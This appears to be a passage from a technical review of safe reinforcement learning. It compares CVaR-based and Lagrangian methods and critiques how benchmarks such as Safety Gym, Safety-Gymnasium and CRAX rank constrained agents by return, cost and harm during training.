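Keswani and colleagues apply CVaR to the Lagrangian method. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, keeps a record of recent episodes and adjusts λ based on the average cost of the worst ones. Suppose the record holds 40 episodes of the erratic robot, one with a cost of 1,000 and the rest with none. An ordinary Lagrangian method compares the average of 25 with the limit of 25 and leaves λ unchanged. An update based on the worst 5%, here two episodes, compares their average of 500 with the same limit and raises λ sharply.

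A neural network also predicts the distribution of future costs so the agent can judge which actions lead to bad episodes. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted CVaR is at most 1/√ε times the typical error in the predicted distribution, where ε is the fraction of worst episodes being considered. That factor is about 4.5 for the worst 5% of episodes and 10 for the worst 1%, so a stricter limit again needs better estimates. They base λ on recorded costs rather than predicted ones because an ordinary prediction error could make a dangerous agent look safe.

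SL-SAC was tested on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per task. Its average cost was below the limit on all ten tasks. On seven of them, counting one tie, it had the lowest average cost of the six methods tested. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian, a standard method that limits the average cost.

| Task | SL-SAC return | SL-SAC cost | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian cost |
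|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity, ant | 3,104 | 3.6 | 1,707 | 13.7 |
| Velocity, walker | 3,004 | 5.1 | 2,582 | 28.2 |
| Circle, Car | 17.7 | 8.9 | 19.6 | 29.3 |
| Circle, Point | 46.7 | 19.2 | 71.6 | 29.0 |
| Goal, Point | 11.0 | 16.9 | 15.0 | 20.0 |

The stricter constraint doesn't seem to reduce returns in the two velocity tasks, but returns are lower in the three navigation tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CVaR, however, because SL-SAC also estimates rewards differently, with several networks and a training method that adds noise. In a separate experiment, Keswani and colleagues changed only ε. Lower values reduced the average cost and left returns about as high, while agents trained with ε = 1, the ordinary average, often reached or exceeded the limit.

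Keswani and colleagues also used a driving simulator with random traffic and a cost limit of 0.1. SL-SAC had a lower average cost than the other methods, but no method met the limit, which they attribute to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

SL-SAC limits cost in the worst episodes, but the costs in its main results are averages. Its average of 16.9 in the Goal task could mean about 17 unsafe steps in every episode, or 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 59 and none in the other 58.

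## Does being safer than the limit count for anything?

In the Goal task, SL-SAC averaged 16.9 unsafe steps per episode under a limit of 25. A CMDP ranks feasible policies by return alone, so SL-SAC would have ranked just as highly with eight more unsafe steps per episode and the same return. Ray and colleagues defend this ranking with a claim about safety itself, but their rules for comparing agents only partly follow that claim.

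### The saturation claim

For Ray and colleagues, the cost limit marks a "saturation point", below which further reductions in cost don't make the system usefully safer.

For some quantities, extra margin beyond the limit has little or no value. A robot that keeps ten metres away from a person is hardly safer than one that keeps five metres away. Battery use is another example if the robot recharges every night, since charge left over in the evening has no value.

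Saturation is harder to justify for the number of unsafe steps. Safety Gym's indicator cost already saturates with distance, because a robot one centimetre outside a hazard and one three metres outside both have a cost of zero. The limit of 25 adds a second saturation point, in the count of unsafe steps. But if touching a fragile vase for 25 steps does damage, touching it for ten probably does less, and leaving it alone does none.

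The consequences are worst when the limit is slack. Under a tight limit, an unsafe step that earns no reward uses up allowance that could have earned some, so the best policy avoids it. Under a slack limit, an optimal policy can include such steps. Suppose the toy robot has a limit of 80 dangerous steps and a fourth behaviour that reaches 20 goals with 75. Fast driving reaches 20 goals with only 60, but both behaviours are optimal.

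Some benchmark limits are also slack. In two of CRAX's eight tasks at the easiest level, even plain PPO finished within the limit. Tomilin and colleagues point out that in those tasks the methods differ only in reward.

### The multi-objective alternative

Ray and colleagues argue for keeping safety separate from the task, which supports both constrained and multi-objective reinforcement learning. They choose the constrained approach because safety saturates, meaning that a policy already within the limit gains nothing by being safer.

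In multi-objective learning, the designer describes each policy by several numbers, here its expected return and its expected cost, without setting a limit on either. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on both and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. For the toy robot, the front runs from idling (no goals, no dangerous steps) through careful driving (10 goals, 10 dangerous steps) to fast driving (20 goals, 60 dangerous steps), with mixtures of neighbouring behaviours in between. An equal mixture of idling and fast driving reaches 10 goals with 30 dangerous steps, so careful driving dominates it and it is not on the front.

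In a Pareto comparison, lower cost at the same return is always an improvement. An algorithm can estimate the whole Pareto front and let the designer choose a policy from it, or the designer can supply a rule for choosing, the simplest being a fixed penalty on cost.

The front also shows the designer how many goals the robot must give up to be safer, before anyone has to choose a limit. With a limit of 25, the toy robot reaches 13 goals. Giving up three of those goals would cut dangerous steps from 25 to 10. A designer who had to set the limit first might never learn this.

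The Pareto front also has drawbacks. A policy that does nothing is on the front, so an undominated policy isn't necessarily good, and the front doesn't separate passing policies from failing ones. With five kinds of harm, the front can have five dimensions. Estimating it may then take a great many policies, and someone still has to choose one of them.

Multi-objective learning may have no standard equivalent of the cost limit, but the thresholded lexicographic methods that Pihlakas describes do include one.

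In practice the two approaches overlap, because training a constrained agent at several limits estimates several points on the front. Tomilin and colleagues did this with PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. This fits the theory, in which the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit.

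A CMDP can also give credit for cost below the limit, if the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward and keeps the constraint:

maximize J_r(π) − w·J_c(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

With d = 25 and w = 0.1, the toy robot still drives fast in 30% of episodes, because each extra dangerous step brings it 0.2 goals, which is more than w. With w = 0.3, it drives carefully in every episode and its cost falls to 10. The designer has to guess w. Too high a value would make the robot stand idle, but with too low a value, policies that exceed the limit are still infeasible. Even a tiny w would rule out the pointless harm in the example with a limit of 80. Safety Gym's experiments in effect set w to zero.

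### How Safety Gym ranks trained agents

Ray and colleagues rank agents that violate the constraints below those that satisfy them. They compare the agents that satisfy the constraints by return and by cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. If two of these agents trained for equally long, one dominates the other when it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Ray and colleagues say other rules may suit other situations.

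Consider three agents under a limit of 25.

| Agent | Final return | Final cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | 0.030 |
| B | 19.9 | 0 | 0.010 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0.040 |

Under Safety Gym's rules, neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has a higher return but also a higher cost rate. A dominates C, which has the same return and a higher cost rate, even though C's final policy takes no unsafe steps and A's takes 24 per episode. If feasible agents were ranked by return alone, A and C would tie ahead of B. If they were compared on both final return and final cost, C would dominate A and B.

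Safety Gym's rules give credit for cost below the limit, but only for cost during training. A safer final policy helps very little. If an agent's cost is 0 instead of 24 for the last tenth of training, its cost rate falls by only 0.0024.

Ray and colleagues expected the cost rate to be controversial. They first argue that a lower cost rate means the agent did fewer unsafe things. It also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, although they warn that a much longer run could hide early harm by averaging it over more steps. An agent that takes 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none afterwards has a cost rate of 0.1 after one million steps and 0.01 after ten million.

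"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also argues that a measure of safety should include all costs, not just the excess over the limit, because equal total costs typically mean equal risk. This is hard to reconcile with saturation, the idea that reducing harm further below the limit makes no useful difference. If that were true, counting only the excess would be right. One could reply that saturation concerns the finished system while this measure, the cost rate, concerns training, but an unsafe step doesn't do less damage once training is over.

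### Normalized scores and the 2019 results

Returns and costs vary greatly between tasks, so Ray and colleagues divide each score by what plain PPO achieved in the same environment:

normalized return = J_r / J_r(PPO)

normalized violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(ε, J_c(PPO) − d)

normalized cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

Here ρ is the cost rate, and ε = 10⁻⁶ prevents division by zero if PPO meets the limit. Suppose PPO has a return of 20 and a cost of 75, and a constrained agent has a return of 12 and a cost of 35. With d = 25, the agent's normalized return is 0.6 and its normalized violation is 10/50, or 0.2. If its cost were 25, 5 or 0, its violation would be zero.

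Cutting the violation off at zero is useful when averaging over environments, because a low cost in one task can't offset a high cost in another. An algorithm with a cost of 0 in one task and 50 in another has an average cost of 25, exactly at the limit, but its average violation is above zero. An algorithm whose cost fluctuates around the limit will also have a slightly positive average violation, because runs below the limit don't offset runs above it.

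The table gives the 2019 results, averaged over the 18 environments with unsafe elements and three training runs in each.

| Algorithm | Normalized return | Normalized violation | Normalized cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

If both Lagrangian methods count as approximately meeting the constraint, they are in the same position as agents A and B. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 38% more than PPO-Lagrangian but caused slightly more harm during training, so neither dominates.

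For researchers with little computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a smaller set of six environments. On that set TRPO-Lagrangian does dominate, with a return of 0.565 against 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. That dominance depends on the 0.001 difference in cost rate, which three runs per environment are far too few to establish.

CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods because it broke the constraint by a wide margin. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in its updates. In *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), a benchmark of 16 tasks in a different physics simulator, CPO's average cost met the limit in 13 tasks. Gronauer gradually reduced the random noise in the agents' actions to zero during training. He also reported the best of nine combinations of settings for each task, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, CPO's poor result in 2019 may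 have had as much to do with the training setup as with CPO itself.

### Later benchmarks

Ji and colleagues explain in the captions to Safety-Gymnasium's results tables that lower cost is better only when the cost is above the limit. For each task, they mark as best the algorithm with the highest return among those that stay within the limit.

In the Velocity task with the ant, the algorithms CUP and FOCOPS tie for the highest return, at 55% of PPO's. CUP's ant exceeds the speed threshold in about 24 steps per episode and FOCOPS's in 15. TRPO-Lagrangian reaches 53% of PPO's return, and its ant exceeds the threshold in only about 4 steps. Under the rule in the caption, CUP still ranks above TRPO-Lagrangian because its return is two percentage points higher, even though its ant exceeds the threshold in about 20 more steps per episode.

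Another score in the same paper, however, rises as cost falls, even below the limit. To compare SafePO with older software, Ji and colleagues divide each algorithm's average return across ten tasks by its average cost. An agent with 10% of PPO's return and 5% of the permitted cost scores 2, while one with 60% of the return and 90% of the permitted cost scores 0.67.

SafePO's version of PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.64 on this measure and its version of CPO scores 0.56. CPO has the higher average return, at 50% of PPO's compared with 44% for PPO-Lagrangian. It scores lower because its average cost is 90% of the limit and PPO-Lagrangian's is 69%, a difference that shouldn't matter if all costs within the limit count as equally safe. CPO's average cost is also below the limit even though it exceeded the limit in all four navigation tasks, because it stayed below it in all six velocity tasks.

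Ji and colleagues also sort the costs that agents incur during training into bands, including "Strongly Unsafe" and "Strongly Safe". PPO-Lagrangian spends more time than CPO in both bands, which they interpret as oscillation. They also warn that too much caution may hurt performance. They therefore treat a cost far below the limit as a sign of an unstable algorithm or a missed chance to earn reward. That would be correct if reducing the cost below the limit made an agent no safer.

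Gronauer likewise ranks agents that meet the limit by return alone, and chooses each algorithm's settings the same way. This favours agents whose cost is close to the limit. The four constrained algorithms he tested met the limit in 52 of their 64 results, and in 40 of those 52 the cost was at least 80% of the limit. In one task, where an ant has to reach a series of goals, three algorithms each earned 32% of the unconstrained return. CPO did so at 46% of the permitted cost and the other two at 94% and 97%, but the three could be ranked only by differences in return too small to show in the table.

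CRAX (Tomilin et al., 2026) uses much the same scoring. An algorithm wins a task if it has the highest reward among the algorithms with a cost below 25. CRAX also reports the share of tasks in which each algorithm stayed below 25.

| Algorithm | Wins in 24 tasks | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% |

The paper calls P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often but won no more tasks than plain PPO, which won two where it happened to stay within the limit. Neither count measures how far below the limit an agent stays. The paper describes some agents in one experiment as overly conservative because they "underutilize the available safety budget".

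Wagner and colleagues avoid the question by setting the limit to zero, so that no policy can be safer than the limit. In their 2025 comparison on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they judge each method by its safety probability and safe return, both of which treat an episode with any violation as a failure. They grey out any method that is Pareto-dominated, meaning that another method does at least as well on both scores and better on at least one. These scores ignore differences above the limit rather than below it, so an episode with one unsafe step counts the same as one with a thousand.

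### Harm during training

Many later comparisons ignore the harm that agents do while learning. Gronauer measures only the final policy, with the random noise switched off. He explicitly disregards earlier violations because a designer may train a robot in simulation and move it to the real world only once it is safe. Wagner and colleagues also assume that training takes place where violations do no damage.

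Scoring only the final policy is reasonable for a simulator, but not for the agents that Ray and colleagues expected to learn in the real world. An algorithm that learned cautiously gets the same score as one that crashed thousands of times on the way to the same result. Gronauer found that none of his algorithms got through training without violations, and concluded that methods of this type may be unsuitable for learning on real robots.

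Tuning adds harm that neither approach measures. Gronauer trained each constrained algorithm four times with each of nine combinations of settings, for 36 runs per task. A cost rate covers only the run that a researcher reports, so it would miss the damage done in the others.

Tomilin and colleagues judge wins by the final policy, but in an appendix they also measure cumulative violation, the average amount by which cost exceeds the limit during training, divided by the limit. Unlike the cost rate, it ignores all harm below the limit. The table compares the two measures for 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25.

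| Cost per episode during training | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0 for half of training, 50 for the other half | 0.025 | 0.5 |

Cumulative violation doesn't distinguish a harmless run from one that stays exactly at the limit, but it does separate a fluctuating run from a steady one with the same cost rate. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that the cost rate misses this second difference, and agreed that a run with large swings in cost is clearly less desirable than a steady one.

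Tomilin and colleagues applied the measure to four algorithms at the easiest level. P3O, which has the most wins overall, had the highest cumulative violation in seven of the eight tasks. In the humanoid Velocity task, its average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself. PPO-Lagrangian and a variant that adjusts λ more smoothly also exceeded the limit during training in that task, while FOCOPS did not. All four met the limit at the end, so a table of final results would show no difference in safety.

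FOCOPS barely learned that task, however, so its lack of violations may be due more to poor progress than to caution. To reveal such cases, Tomilin and colleagues report cumulative violation alongside a measure of how early each method earned its reward.

They calculate cumulative violation from periodic evaluations of the policy during training. Ray and colleagues had recommended counting everything the agent does, not only its behaviour in separate tests. If an agent acts more randomly during training than during evaluation, the evaluations will miss some of the harm.
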